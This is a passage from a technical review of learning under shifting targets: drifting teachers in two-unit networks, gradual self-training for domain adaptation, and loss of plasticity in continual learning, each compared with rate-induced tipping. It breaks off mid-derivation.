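For sigmoidal units and a fixed teacher, Straat and colleagues' formula gives an error of about 0.76 at the start of training and 0.012 on the plateau. Most of the error is therefore gone before the units specialise, and specialisation removes the rest.

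The frozen landscape has two perfect solutions, because either student unit can copy either teacher unit. The plateau is a saddle on the boundary between their basins, so it is an edge state. A small difference between the student units grows exponentially there, at a rate that Straat and colleagues call $\lambda_s$, which is an eigenvalue of the equations linearised around the plateau and is positive when the teacher is fixed.

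Learning amplifies the difference between a unit's overlaps with the two teacher vectors, while the loss of alignment caused by drift shrinks it at the rate $\tilde\delta$. For sigmoidal units, the equations give a growth rate of about 0.066 without drift. Drift lowers this rate by $\tilde\delta$, plus a little more because it also moves the plateau, so the net growth rate reaches zero near $\tilde\delta = 0.062$.

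Straat and colleagues put the critical drift at about 0.0615 for the sigmoidal network and 0.225 for the ReLU network. Above these values $\lambda_s$ is negative, the plateau is stable, and any specialisation dies away. The activation function also changes the difficulty of the task, so the gap between the two values does not mean that ReLU networks are nearly four times as robust. Straat and colleagues warn against comparing the two networks' training times for this reason, and the same caution applies to critical drifts because they are rates per unit of training time.

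Below the critical drift, the student still leaves the plateau, but more slowly. The time it takes is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda_s$, so it diverges as the drift approaches the critical value. For sigmoidal units, the same calculation gives a small initial difference that takes about five times as long to grow at a drift of 0.05 as without drift. Someone running a short experiment could easily mistake this delay for a permanent failure to specialise.

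The specialised state also gets worse as the drift increases. The student lags behind the teacher, and its units become more alike. At the critical drift, the error of the specialised state equals that of the plateau. For sigmoidal units, the error formula gives about 0.031 at that point, nearly three times the plateau error with a fixed teacher.

In the sigmoidal network, when the drift is between 0.036 and the critical value, the student specialises but ends with a higher error than it had on the plateau. The ReLU network has no such range. Straat and colleagues traced the higher error to the length of the student's vectors. Drift reduces their alignment with the teacher's vectors but not their length, so a student vector can remain long while much of it points in directions the teacher's vectors have moved away from.

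### What the simulations covered

To check the equations, Straat and colleagues trained actual networks with $N = 500$ and a learning rate of 0.05, averaging 10 runs per setting. They tested the sigmoidal networks at relative drifts of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the ReLU networks at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The errors on the plateau and at the end of training closely matched the theory. The plateau lengths agreed less well because they depend on small initial differences that arise by chance in a finite network.

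The highest sigmoidal drift in these runs, 0.05, is below the critical value, so they test the theory only below that value. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2018) covered both sides with an earlier version of the model in *Statistical Mechanics of On-Line Learning Under Concept Drift*, training the same sigmoidal network at a learning rate of 0.5. With $\delta = 0.005$ the units specialised, and with $\delta = 0.03$ they remained on the plateau, both in the equations and in a single simulated run with $N = 500$.

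### Does a higher learning rate help?

The 2020 paper prints the rescaled drift as $\tilde\delta = \eta\delta$, which would mean that raising the learning rate makes the same drift harder to follow. Its equations imply the opposite. The rescaled time is $\tilde\alpha = \eta\alpha$, and dividing the equation for $R_{im}$ by $\eta$ gives

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{d\tilde\alpha} = F_{im} - \frac{\delta}{\eta}R_{im}$$

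so the drift in rescaled time has to be $\delta/\eta$.

The 2018 experiment supports this reading. Its failed run had a drift of 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.5. The printed formula multiplies them to give a relative drift of 0.015, which is so far below the critical value of 0.0615 that the student should have specialised easily. Dividing the drift by the learning rate instead gives 0.06, close to the critical value. This is still slightly below it, but a learning rate of 0.5 is not small, and the critical value ignores the noise term.

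The critical drift in the original units is therefore about $0.0615\,\eta$ for sigmoidal units, or about 0.0031 at the learning rate of 0.05 used in the 2020 simulations. At this drift, a teacher vector turns by roughly 0.2 degrees per example, and its overlap with its starting position falls to 37% after about 160,000 examples. Without drift, a difference between the student units takes about 150,000 examples to grow by a factor of about 2.7, the inverse of 37%. The student can specialise only if it amplifies such differences faster than the teacher's movement erases them.

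Raising the learning rate raises the critical drift in proportion, as it does the critical speed of a steady slide. But in a random walk, the teacher turns by an angle of about $\sqrt{2\delta/N}$ with each example, so the drift $\delta$ is proportional to the square of that angle. Quadrupling the learning rate therefore only doubles the turn per example that the student can follow.

The proportionality also holds only at low learning rates, because the neglected noise grows with $\eta^2$. The 2018 paper illustrates both limits with learning vector quantisation, a classifier that stores a typical example, or prototype, of each class and assigns each input to the class of the nearest prototype. When the centres of two equally common classes drifted, the classifier guessed at random if the learning rate was close to zero, and its error also increased if the learning rate was very high.

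### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the student's weights by a small fraction, $\gamma/N$, before each update, so older examples have less influence on the current weights. In the equations, it changes the loss of alignment from $\delta R_{im}$ to $(\delta + \gamma)R_{im}$ and shrinks the $Q_{ik}$ at the rate $2\gamma$. This removes length that the student's vectors gained from outdated examples, but it adds to the loss of alignment that prevents specialisation.

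The table lists relative values, so both drift and decay are divided by $\eta$.

| | Sigmoidal units | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Critical drift without decay | 0.0615 | 0.225 |
| Drift in the weight-decay test | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Decay that prevents specialisation at that drift | 0.0255 | 1.125 |
| Effect of light decay on the final error | lower | lower |
| Effect of light decay on the plateau | longer | shorter |

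With sigmoidal units, decay behaves much like extra drift. At a drift of 0.03, the network is 0.0315 below the critical value, and a decay of 0.0255 is enough to use up that margin. The best decay setting is below this limit, and the error rises quickly on either side of that setting.

The ReLU network tolerates much faster drift. A small amount of weight decay increases $\lambda_s$ in this network, so the student leaves the plateau sooner, and it also ends with a lower error. Straat and colleagues hypothesise that the ReLU's simple shape lets the student pick out features of the teacher from a short window of recent examples.

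Weight decay also had mixed effects on the prototype classifier. It could reduce the error markedly when the class centres drifted. In the 2020 paper, the centres stayed fixed while the class proportions shifted steadily, switched suddenly or oscillated. The classifier followed all three patterns reasonably well without decay. Decay slightly increased its error on the current mixture because it shortens the prototypes, which limits how far the boundary between the classes can move.

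*Learning to Forget* (2026) addresses the difficulty of choosing the decay by introducing FADE, a method that adapts a separate decay rate for each weight during training. In one test, a linear tracking problem where a randomly chosen relevant weight changed sign every 20 steps, FADE arrived at different decay rates for the relevant and irrelevant weights. However, a linear model has no hidden units to specialise, so this test cannot show whether adaptive decay would help a network leave a plateau.

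### How close this comes to rate-induced tipping

Perfect solutions for the student always exist, however fast the teacher moves, because an exact copy of the teacher has zero error. Slowing the same kind of drift below the critical value lets the student specialise again. In this case, therefore, the minimum persists and the failure depends on the drift rate. The experiments with cycling losses could not establish both.

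The standard theorems still don't cover this network, because they assume a smooth path of change that eventually settles, whereas this teacher moves in a new random direction at every step and never settles. The similarity is in the equations for the overlaps, where the random drift becomes a constant term, just as steady motion does in a frame that moves with the landscape. In both cases the tracked state disappears through a bifurcation of the transformed equations, although the minimum on the frozen landscape survives.

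The sliding valley and the two-unit network have different bifurcations. In the valley, the tracked state meets the edge state, both vanish, and the ball runs away. The network has two mirror-image tracked states, one for each way of pairing student and teacher units. As the drift increases, they approach the plateau from opposite sides and merge with it, and the plateau becomes stable. The network's symmetry and the gradual merging of the errors suggest a pitchfork bifurcation. The specialised state fades out without a sudden jump to a distant solution.

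Because specialisation fades in this way, the student can regain it. If the teacher slows down, the plateau becomes unstable again and the student specialises after a delay. Its two units may end up swapped, but its output would be equally good. Slowing the drift does not bring back a parameter that has tipped into a poor valley of the two-valley curve.

The simulated students all began unspecialised, so the runs directly show only a failure to *reach* the specialised state. The equations imply that an already specialised student would also lose its specialisation under strong drift, since in the 2018 analysis only the unspecialised state is stable there. Sahu and colleagues did start their student from an established solution, but they measured only output error, because reordering or rescaling the hidden units can change the parameters without changing the output. Also recording the overlaps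 between individual units would show whether the student had stayed specialised.

The gentle transition may be peculiar to networks with two hidden units. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* studied the same kind of network with a fixed training set and a fixed target. Once the training set passed a critical size, specialisation set in continuously with two hidden units, but not with three or more. For a very large number of hidden units, *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* (1999) found a first-order transition, in which the state jumps. If drift has a similar effect, a wide network could lose its specialisation abruptly and regain it only at a much lower drift. Straat and colleagues analysed only networks with two hidden units, though they expect their main results to carry over to larger networks, with richer behaviour in the details.

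### Before and after the two-unit model

Physicists had studied drifting targets since the early 1990s in the perceptron, a classifier with no hidden units. Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha (1998), in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*, reviewed this work and derived the best possible learning rule of a certain type. For slow random drift of the same kind, and labels without errors, the share of misclassified inputs settles at

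$$e \approx 0.45\,\delta^{1/3}$$

so the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error. Even very slow drift leaves some error, but this law contains no critical drift. A perceptron has no hidden units that could take on different roles, and so no plateau of this kind.

Later work has extended the method more than the drift result. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) gave the student more hidden units than its fixed teacher and found that the plateau lengthened in proportion to the number of student units, $K$, because the output normalisation effectively divides the learning rate by $K$. If drift subtracts from the escape rate there as it does in the two-unit network, a student with more units would tolerate proportionally less drift unless its learning rate were raised to compensate.

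*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses the same kind of overlap equations to calculate optimal training schedules, including learning-rate schedules. Adding the drift term to this calculation could show when to raise the learning rate so that a student leaves the plateau before the teacher speeds up, and how far to lower it afterwards without losing specialisation.

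## Self-training on data that shifts step by step without labels

In the two-unit network, a teacher supplied the correct output for every example, however fast it drifted. In *gradual domain adaptation*, the learner has correct labels only at the start. It then receives a series of unlabelled datasets, each slightly different from the one before, and has to label them itself. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) presented the first theory of when this works. The theory limits how far the data may move in one step but, in the best case, not in total. Rate-induced tipping has a similar limit on speed, although Kumar and colleagues do not draw the comparison. Their main theorem only resembles a result about tipping, but a special case they also analysed has the same mathematical form.

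### Labels from the learner's own predictions

One test case was Portraits, a dataset of American high school yearbook photographs. The task is to tell male from female students as hairstyles, clothes and photography change over the decades. The labelled *source* data were the 2,000 oldest photographs, from 1905 to 1935, and the *target* data were 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973. The 14,000 photographs between them were unlabelled and ordered by date.

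Gradual self-training works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to predict a label for every example in the next dataset. These predictions are the *pseudolabels*.
3. Discard the 10% of examples on which the classifier is least confident.
4. Train the classifier on the rest as if the pseudolabels were true, with some form of regularisation, which restricts how complicated or how extreme the classifier can become.
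5. Go back to step 2 with the next dataset, and stop after the target.

Direct adaptation skips the datasets in between and self-trains on the target alone.

A small example from the same paper shows how the two can differ. A horizontal line divides a plane, and the source classifier labels everything above it positive and everything below it negative. The positive examples start at a point on the right, one unit above the line, and the negative examples start at a point on the left, one unit below it. At each step, the positive examples move down and the negative ones move up by two thirds of a unit. After one step, both groups are still on their original sides, a third of a unit from the line. After two steps, they have swapped sides, and the source classifier gets every example wrong.

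Self-training directly on the final positions cannot repair this, because all the pseudolabels there are wrong and the new classifier learns the reversed labels perfectly. Gradual self-training first retrains on the halfway positions, where all the pseudolabels are still right. The groups there are far apart horizontally but close together in height, so a classifier that must keep a margin from both has to tilt its line towards the vertical. The tilted line labels the final positions correctly.

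A vertical line would have separated the two groups correctly from start to finish. In the source data, though, a horizontal line separated them equally well, so nothing in that data favored the vertical one.

### The margin condition

The theorems cover linear classifiers, which give each example $x$ a score $s = w\cdot x + b$ and predict the sign of the score. Regularisation limits the length of $w$ to at most $R$. The true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is the *ramp loss*, which is 0 if $ys \ge 1$, 1 if $ys \le 0$, and $1 - ys$ in between.

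The *margin* is the distance between an example and the boundary where the score is zero. Moving an example by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $Rd$. An example with zero loss has a score of at least 1 in magnitude with the correct sign, so its margin is at least $1/R$.

To measure a shift, pair the examples before it with the examples after it so that the farthest-moving example moves as little as possible. The distance that this example moves is the *Wasserstein-infinity distance*. Kumar and colleagues measure it for each class separately and call the larger of the two $\rho$. They also assume that the proportions of the classes stay the same. Their condition for a gradual shift is

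$$\rho < \frac{1}{R}$$

so that no example moves as far as the margin in a single step.

Suppose the classes are always separable with this margin, the unlabelled data are unlimited, and the classifier starts with zero loss. After a step shorter than $1/R$, every example is still on the correct side of the boundary, so every pseudolabel is correct. Training on these labels is then the same as training on true ones, and it produces a classifier with zero loss and the full margin. The next step therefore starts under the same conditions as the first, and the error stays at zero over any number of such steps and any total distance.

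### How small errors compound

A classifier that starts with a small loss has a much weaker guarantee. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is its loss after step $t$ and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on the new data, then with unlimited data

$$\mathcal{L}_{t+1} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,\mathcal{L}_t + \alpha^*$$

With $n$ examples per dataset, a further term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ comes on top.

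The $1/(1-\rho R)$ in the factor comes from bounding the share of wrong pseudolabels. Only examples that were already on the wrong side of the boundary, or within $\rho$ of it, can be on the wrong side after the shift. Each of them has a loss of at least $1-\rho R$, so they make up at most a share $\mathcal{L}_t/(1-\rho R)$ of the data. The 2 comes from wrong pseudolabels having two effects: they raise the best classifier's loss on the pseudolabels, and they can leave an equal amount of loss on the true labels uncounted.

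When each step is half the margin, $\rho R = 0.5$ and the factor is 4. If a perfect classifier exists at every step, a starting loss of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.004 after one step, 0.016 after two, 0.064 after three and 0.256 after four. After five steps the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible loss, so it no longer limits the loss.

Smaller steps help only up to a point, because each step multiplies the bound on the loss by at least 2. If the data move two margins in total, the bound is lowest with three steps, at 216 times the starting loss. With ten steps, it is more than 9,500 times the starting loss.

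Kumar and colleagues also constructed an example to show that exponential growth can happen even with unlimited data and a perfect classifier available throughout. The example is one-dimensional, with $R = 1$. Half of the data are negative examples at −10, and most of the positive examples are at 1. The classifier's threshold is at 0. A small share $\alpha$ of the data consists of positive examples at −0.45, on the wrong side of the threshold. A threshold at −5 would classify everything correctly.

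Now a group of positive examples, $0.8\alpha$ in size, moves from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.45. Both moves are shorter than the margin of 1. At 0.5 the group still gets positive labels, but it is too close to the threshold to have zero loss. Moving the threshold far enough left to give the group its full margin would put the stranded examples, which have negative pseudolabels, on the positive side. That would add slightly more loss than it removes, so the threshold stays where it is. The group then crosses it, gets negative labels and joins the stranded examples. There are now 1.8 times as many stranded examples, enough to keep the threshold in place against a group 1.8 times as large. From a starting error of 0.001, the error reaches about 0.2 after 18 steps.

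The positions here differ from the published ones, which put the stranded examples at −0.1 and double the error every two steps. With those positions, a threshold at −0.5 or further left has the lowest ramp loss at the first step, and it would correct all the errors. Putting the stranded examples at −0.45 avoids this, and the error still grows exponentially.

Whether slower movement would help depends on the sizes of the groups. If the group of $0.8\alpha$ moved in steps shorter than 0.4, it would stop at least once between 0 and 0.43. Its loss there would be large enough to make moving the threshold worthwhile, and a learner that always found the lowest loss would recover completely. The loss of a group of $0.4\alpha$ is never large enough, so the error grows by 40% with each group that crosses, however small the steps are.

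Self-training can increase the loss even when the data do not shift. Repeating it $T$ times on the same distribution can raise a loss of $\alpha_0$ to at most $(T+1)\alpha_0$. After five rounds, a loss of 0.001 could grow to at most 0.006, whereas it would stay at 0.001 without self-training. The bound grows linearly because each round can add only as much loss as there are examples near the classifier's boundary, and no new examples arrive there without a shift.

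### Why the classifier moves at all

A classifier's pseudolabels match its own predictions, so they do not by themselves make it change. Without a limit on the length of $w$, it can reach zero loss by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which leaves every prediction the same. Regularisation prevents this, so the classifier has to restore its margin by moving the boundary away from the examples that have come close, which lets it follow the data.

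The pseudolabels also have to be hard, meaning each is either positive or negative. If the classifier instead trains on its own probabilities, such as 70% positive, its current parameters already give the lowest possible loss.

The type of loss matters too. The more common *hinge loss* keeps rising as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few distant, mislabelled examples can outweigh all the others. Kumar and colleagues give a case in which self-training with the hinge loss gets every example wrong after two small shifts, even though one fixed classifier has zero loss throughout. The ramp loss prevents this by capping the loss of each example at 1. They still recommend the hinge loss in practice because it is easier to optimise.

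### What the 2020 experiments found

Kumar and colleagues ran their tests on three datasets. The first was two clouds of points in 100 dimensions that changed position and shape. The second was rotating MNIST, handwritten digits turned by angles that rise from 0 to 60 degrees, with each image used at only one angle. The third was Portraits. For the two image datasets they used a small convolutional network, which was 97% to 98% accurate on new examples from the source. The table gives the accuracy on the target.

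| Method | Clouds | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third row is the most informative comparison. On rotating MNIST, the network reached 38% accuracy when it trained on all the unlabelled images together and 88% when it trained on the same images in order, so the gain came from the order, not the extra data.

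Regularisation mattered as much as the theory suggests. Without dropout and batch normalisation, which both have a regularising effect, the accuracy of gradual self-training fell to 46% on rotating MNIST and 77% on Portraits. The paper's summary compares these figures with the 88% and 84% in the table. In the controlled comparison, where both versions started from the same source network, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on rotating MNIST and from 82.6% to 76.5% on Portraits. With soft labels, the accuracies were 44.1% on rotating MNIST and 80.1% on Portraits.

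In another rotating MNIST test, regularisation remained important with more data, whereas in ordinary training it matters less as the amount of data grows. With 2,000 images per step, the network reached 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without it. With 20,000 images per step, it reached 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it.

When the target in Portraits was moved further into the future, with 20,000 intermediate photographs instead of 14,000, the accuracy of gradual adaptation fell to 60.6%. Direct adaptation reached 56.5%. The proportions of male and female students also changed over the years, which the theory does not allow for, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this change from that of distance.

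### Which distance makes a shift gradual

Gradual self-training can fail even when the shift looks gradual. Kumar and colleagues kept the same source and target digits but replaced the steadily turning images in between with mixtures of images at the source and target angles. The share at the target angle was 5% in the first mixture, 10% in the next, and so on in twenty steps. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, about the same as the 33.0% from direct adaptation.

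Only a twentieth of the images changed at each step, but each of those rotated by about 55 degrees at once. The classifier had never seen an image at an angle in between, so it labelled the rotated images no better than it would have labelled the target images, and it could learn nothing from those labels.

The Wasserstein-infinity distance captures this because it depends on the farthest-moving example. Other Wasserstein distances average over all the examples. $W_1$ is the average distance moved, and $W_2$ is the square root of the average squared distance. Suppose all the examples start at one point and, twenty steps later, end at another a distance $D$ away.

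| Distance between neighbouring datasets | Every example moves a little | A twentieth of the examples jump |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | $0.05D$ | $0.05D$ |
| $W_2$ | $0.05D$ | $0.22D$ |
| $W_\infty$ | $0.05D$ | $D$ |

The two kinds of change are equally gradual when measured by $W_1$, but in the experiment one led to 88% accuracy and the other to 34%.

A single outlier can make $W_\infty$ very large. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out that two datasets can be very close in $W_1$ and $W_2$ but arbitrarily far apart in $W_\infty$. Real data nearly always include a few examples that match nothing in the previous dataset, so the margin condition, read strictly, would rule out almost every real shift, including those that gradual self-training handles well.

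### Milder growth and the best number of steps

Wang, Li and Zhao replaced the exponential bound with one in which errors add up instead of multiplying. For $T$ steps with $n$ unlabelled examples each, the final loss is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the loss on the source and $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighbouring datasets, in any Wasserstein distance. The $O$ hides constant factors, and the $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithms. $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path from source to target. The term $T/\sqrt{n}$ is the accumulated error from having only $n$ examples at each step, and the last term shrinks as the learner sees more data in total.

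This bound is easier to satisfy but guarantees less. Its proof begins with a lemma that applies to any classifier whose output cannot change too abruptly. When the data shift, such a classifier's loss changes by at most a constant times the distance they move. If it never adapts, its final loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon_0$ plus a constant times $T\Delta$, a bound of the same form without the sampling errors. The theorem limits how much self-training can increase the loss, but it doesn't explain why self-training works better than leaving the classifier unchanged.

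The earlier theory requires each step to be shorter than the margin and, for a classifier without errors, allows any total distance, whereas the new theory allows steps of any length but lets the loss grow with the length of the path. Under $W_1$, the paths of the turning digits and the mixtures have the same length, so the new theory cannot distinguish them either.

More steps increase one term in the formula and reduce another, which suggests that some number of steps is best, but the formula does not determine that number. If the path has a fixed length and every hidden constant is 1, the sum of the two sampling terms is smallest at about 0.6 of a step, so an optimum at several steps has to come from the hidden constants and logarithms.

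Wang, Li and Zhao ran gradual self-training with different numbers of steps on rotating MNIST, digits with shifting brightness, Portraits, and a table of forest data ordered by distance from water. In all four cases, the error on the target fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. With too few steps, each shift is large enough to make the pseudolabels unreliable, while too many steps add error from the extra rounds of self-training.

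### Building the missing datasets

In practice, intermediate datasets often don't exist. A hospital that buys a new scanner has images from the old and new scanners but none from a machine halfway between. The path-length bound suggests constructing intermediate data along the shortest path from source to target. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) turned this idea into a method called GOAT, which uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

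*SWAT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) generates the intermediate data among the network's internal features. One network shifts the features of source examples towards those of the next dataset, while a second learns to tell the shifted features from real ones, which forces the first to improve. A window then slides from each dataset to the next in small increments. The shifted features keep the true labels of their source examples, so the classifier no longer depends only on its own predictions.

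SWAT helps most when real intermediate data are scarce. With only two datasets given on rotated MNIST, it reached 88.1% accuracy, against 54.9% for plain gradual self-training and 53.5% for GOAT. With six, SWAT reached 96.7%, plain gradual self-training 75.6% and GOAT 85.8%. Moving the window gradually helped modestly. In the two-dataset case, accuracy was 84.1% with the window fixed at the midpoint and 86.1% with it placed at random.

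Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, construct the intermediate examples directly from samples of the source and the target, without estimating the target's probability density. Earlier methods estimated this density first and then moved the source examples towards the dense regions. When the estimate was poor, examples ended up where no real data lie. Each step of the new method moves the examples to make them more like the target without carrying them far, and a step-size parameter sets the balance. The method measures movement by the average squared distance, as in $W_2$, so a few examples could still move further than the margin in one step.

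Two related methods smooth the transition between existing datasets. *GDO* (Wang and Huang, 2025) trains on two neighbouring datasets at once and gradually shifts the weight in the loss from the first to the second. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does the same and also renews the pseudolabels for each batch, using a classifier that has already learned from the previous batches. This blending resembles the mixtures that failed in 2020, but here the two datasets are neighbours, so the examples that gain weight have moved only a short way.

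*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole change as a continuous flow. Its method, FlowGDA, learns a velocity at each point in the network's feature space, and these velocities carry the features of one dataset smoothly onto those of the next. The method still needs real intermediate datasets in the right order.

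| Method | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training (2020) | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| GOAT (2023) | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| SWAT (2025) | 96.7% | 87.4% |
| GDO (2025) | 97.6% | 86.1% |
| FlowGDA (2026) | 97.0% | 87.6% |

These figures, which the recent papers print side by side, are not fully comparable. The first row matches the controlled comparison of Kumar and colleagues, who rotated the digits by up to 60 degrees, whereas SWAT and GDO rotated them by only 45. The comparison within *SWAT*, with six given datasets, is fairer. There, the gain over plain self-training is even larger on rotated MNIST, at 21 points, and is 6.5 points on Portraits.

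Huang, Cao and colleagues also tested how much the intermediate data and their order matter in FlowGDA. On Portraits, accuracy rose from 80.9% with no intermediate datasets to 83.2% with one, 85.1% with two and 87.6% with six. When they put the datasets in random order, accuracy was 81.7%, barely better than with none, and in reverse order it was 79.8%. Skipping training on the earliest steps lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while skipping the latest lowered it by 1.5, as one would expect if early errors carry through to the end.

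### How close this comes to rate-induced tipping

The two sliding groups on the sheet of paper have the features that first suggest tipping. A perfect classifier exists throughout, but self-training loses it after a single large shift and keeps it if the same shift is split into two steps. For a classifier without errors, the margin works like a critical speed of $1/R$ per round of training, and the total distance the groups move doesn't matter.

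The mechanism differs from rate-induced tipping, however, because gradual self-training trains fully on each dataset before moving on, so in theory no lag carries over between steps. The process is closer to a large jump split into smaller ones than to a steady slide. If the data move by more than the margin in one step, collecting data more often would help, but training faster would not.

A second difference is that the learner helps create its own loss landscape. A displaced classifier produces different labels, and these labels make its new position look correct. Errors, such as those on the stranded examples, can therefore persist and multiply even when every step is well below the limit. Slow change also does not guarantee tracking, as it would for a stable state that strongly attracts the system. The groups of $0.4\alpha$ make the classifier fail at every speed, and each additional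 round of self-training can add errors. For these reasons, the general margin theorem only resembles a result about rate-induced tipping.

The resemblance is much closer in a special case that Kumar and colleagues also studied, with two round, equally common clouds of points, one for each class, on opposite sides of the origin. The loss on unlabelled data is high when many points are near the boundary, so it is lowest when the boundary runs midway between the clouds, and this minimum moves as the clouds move. In each round, the learner minimises this loss within a distance of 0.5 from its previous parameters, where a full-length $w$ has length 1. They proved that the learner finds the best classifier exactly in every round if it starts within 0.25 of the best one and the centre of each cloud never moves between rounds by more than a quarter of its minimum distance from the origin. Under these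 conditions, an initial error disappears in the first round instead of compounding.

If the clouds circle the origin at this minimum distance, the condition allows them to turn by about 14 degrees per round, so they can complete a half-turn and swap places in 13 rounds. The unlabelled data then look exactly as they did at the start, but every label has changed. No method that uses only the first and last datasets could detect this change, whereas gradual self-training tracks it without error.

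This landscape also has a second minimum, with the same boundary but all the labels reversed. For classifiers of full length, the border between the two basins is at a right angle to the best direction, because the unlabelled loss rises steadily up to that angle and then falls. The distance limit of 0.5 lets such a classifier turn by only about 30 degrees per round. If the clouds turn by 60 degrees every round, the classifier stays in the correct basin after the first turn, but it falls further behind each time and crosses the border within a few rounds. Slower turning would have prevented this, and both minima exist throughout, so the failure has the mathematical form of rate-induced tipping. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse this failure, but it follows from their model.

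Once the classifier has settled in the reversed minimum, its pseudolabels are almost all wrong, but its unlabelled loss is as low as before and so does not reveal the error. Slowing the clouds down does not return the classifier to the correct minimum. Correct labels from outside could reveal the reversal, and SWAT and FlowGDA retain some by continuing to use the labelled source data during adaptation. When Huang, Cao and colleagues removed the part of their loss that depends on source labels, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on rotated MNIST and 2.8 points on Portraits. Because those labels describe only the source data, their ability to correct the classifier on later data is limited by how well the learned flow matches old examples to new ones.

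## Abrupt and gradual task changes in continual learning

Gradual self-training can go wrong because the learner has to supply its own labels. In *continual learning*, the learner gets correct labels for every task, but the tasks keep changing, and many networks still learn later tasks less well than earlier ones. This is called *loss of plasticity*, and it differs from forgetting, which is worse performance on old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of photograph apart. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new photographs correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

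Each of those tasks replaced the previous one all at once, as is usual in research on plasticity. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that the loss of plasticity depends closely on how abruptly tasks change, and that gradual change reduces it substantially. They attribute this to small changes leaving the parameters inside the basin of the new minimum. This explanation resembles the theory of rate-induced tipping, but their theorem limits the size of each change, not its speed.

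### Fifty small changes instead of one

Liu and Mou divide each change of task into stages. A number $\alpha$ rises from 0 (the old task) to 1 (the new one), and at each stage the network trains on something in between. They create the stages in three ways:

- *Output interpolation* blends the labels, so that an image can have a label partway between two classes.
- *Input interpolation* blends the inputs, for example by averaging the old and new versions of an image pixel by pixel.
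- *Task sampling* leaves every example intact and draws a growing share of them from the new task.

They used four benchmarks. The first two measure whether a network can still fit its training data, and the other two measure how well it does on new examples.

| Benchmark | What changes with each task | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random image labels (MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet) | every image gets a new random label | small fully connected network for MNIST, ResNet-18 for the others |
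| Random text | an arbitrary pairing of input and output strings | one block of the language model T5-small |
| Permuted pixels (EMNIST, handwritten characters) | the order of the pixels | small fully connected network |
| Bigram cipher | the code that turns pairs of symbols into the output | one block of T5-small |

With abrupt changes and no remedy, the network on randomly labelled MNIST fell from 100% training accuracy to chance within 50 tasks. On the cipher, the test score (overlap with the correct output) fell to 20% after 50 tasks. When the pixels were permuted, test accuracy dropped by only about 10% over 100 tasks, probably because the network could reuse features it had already learned.

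Liu and Mou then varied the size of the stages on MNIST, using blended labels, and on the cipher, using task sampling.

| Step in $\alpha$ | Stages per change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | sharp drop after about 20 tasks on MNIST and 12 on the cipher |
| 0.5 | 2 | smaller declines, but still unsatisfactory |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 10 and 20 | better with each reduction in step size |
| 0.02 | 50 | near-perfect accuracy throughout |

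In the main MNIST experiment, which also used 50 stages, Liu and Mou still saw a minor loss of plasticity after task 35.

They compared gradual change with four remedies for abrupt change. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, Shrink and Perturb shrinks the weights and adds noise to them, spectral regularisation limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, and ReDO restarts inactive units. L2 regularisation kept ResNet-18 near perfect on both of the larger image sets but did not slow the decline of the small MNIST network. Shrink and Perturb and spectral regularisation did well on the language tasks but were erratic on random image labels. ReDO helped somewhat with images and little with language. All four remedies largely preserved plasticity on permuted pixels, where little was lost even without them.

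Gradual change matched or beat the best of the other remedies on most benchmarks. Liu and Mou tuned those remedies separately for each benchmark but used 50 stages of gradual change on every benchmark, which they count as an advantage of their approach. But the best kind of gradual change varied. Blended labels worked best for random image labels and task sampling worked best for language, so someone facing a new problem would still have to choose between them. Blending also requires the old and new tasks to be available at the same time, which the other remedies do not.

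### The basin argument, premise by premise

The theorem first assumes *local convexity*, which means that within a ball of radius $r$ around the current minimum $x^*$, the loss curves upwards in every direction with a curvature of at least $\mu$. Gradient descent that starts in this ball with a low enough learning rate converges to the minimum.

The second premise is that each change to the landscape is small. Liu and Mou write the new loss as the old one with its parameters passed through a matrix $W$:

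$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(Wx)$$

The new minimum is then at $W^{-1}x^*$. If $W$ is close enough to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the minimum moves by at most

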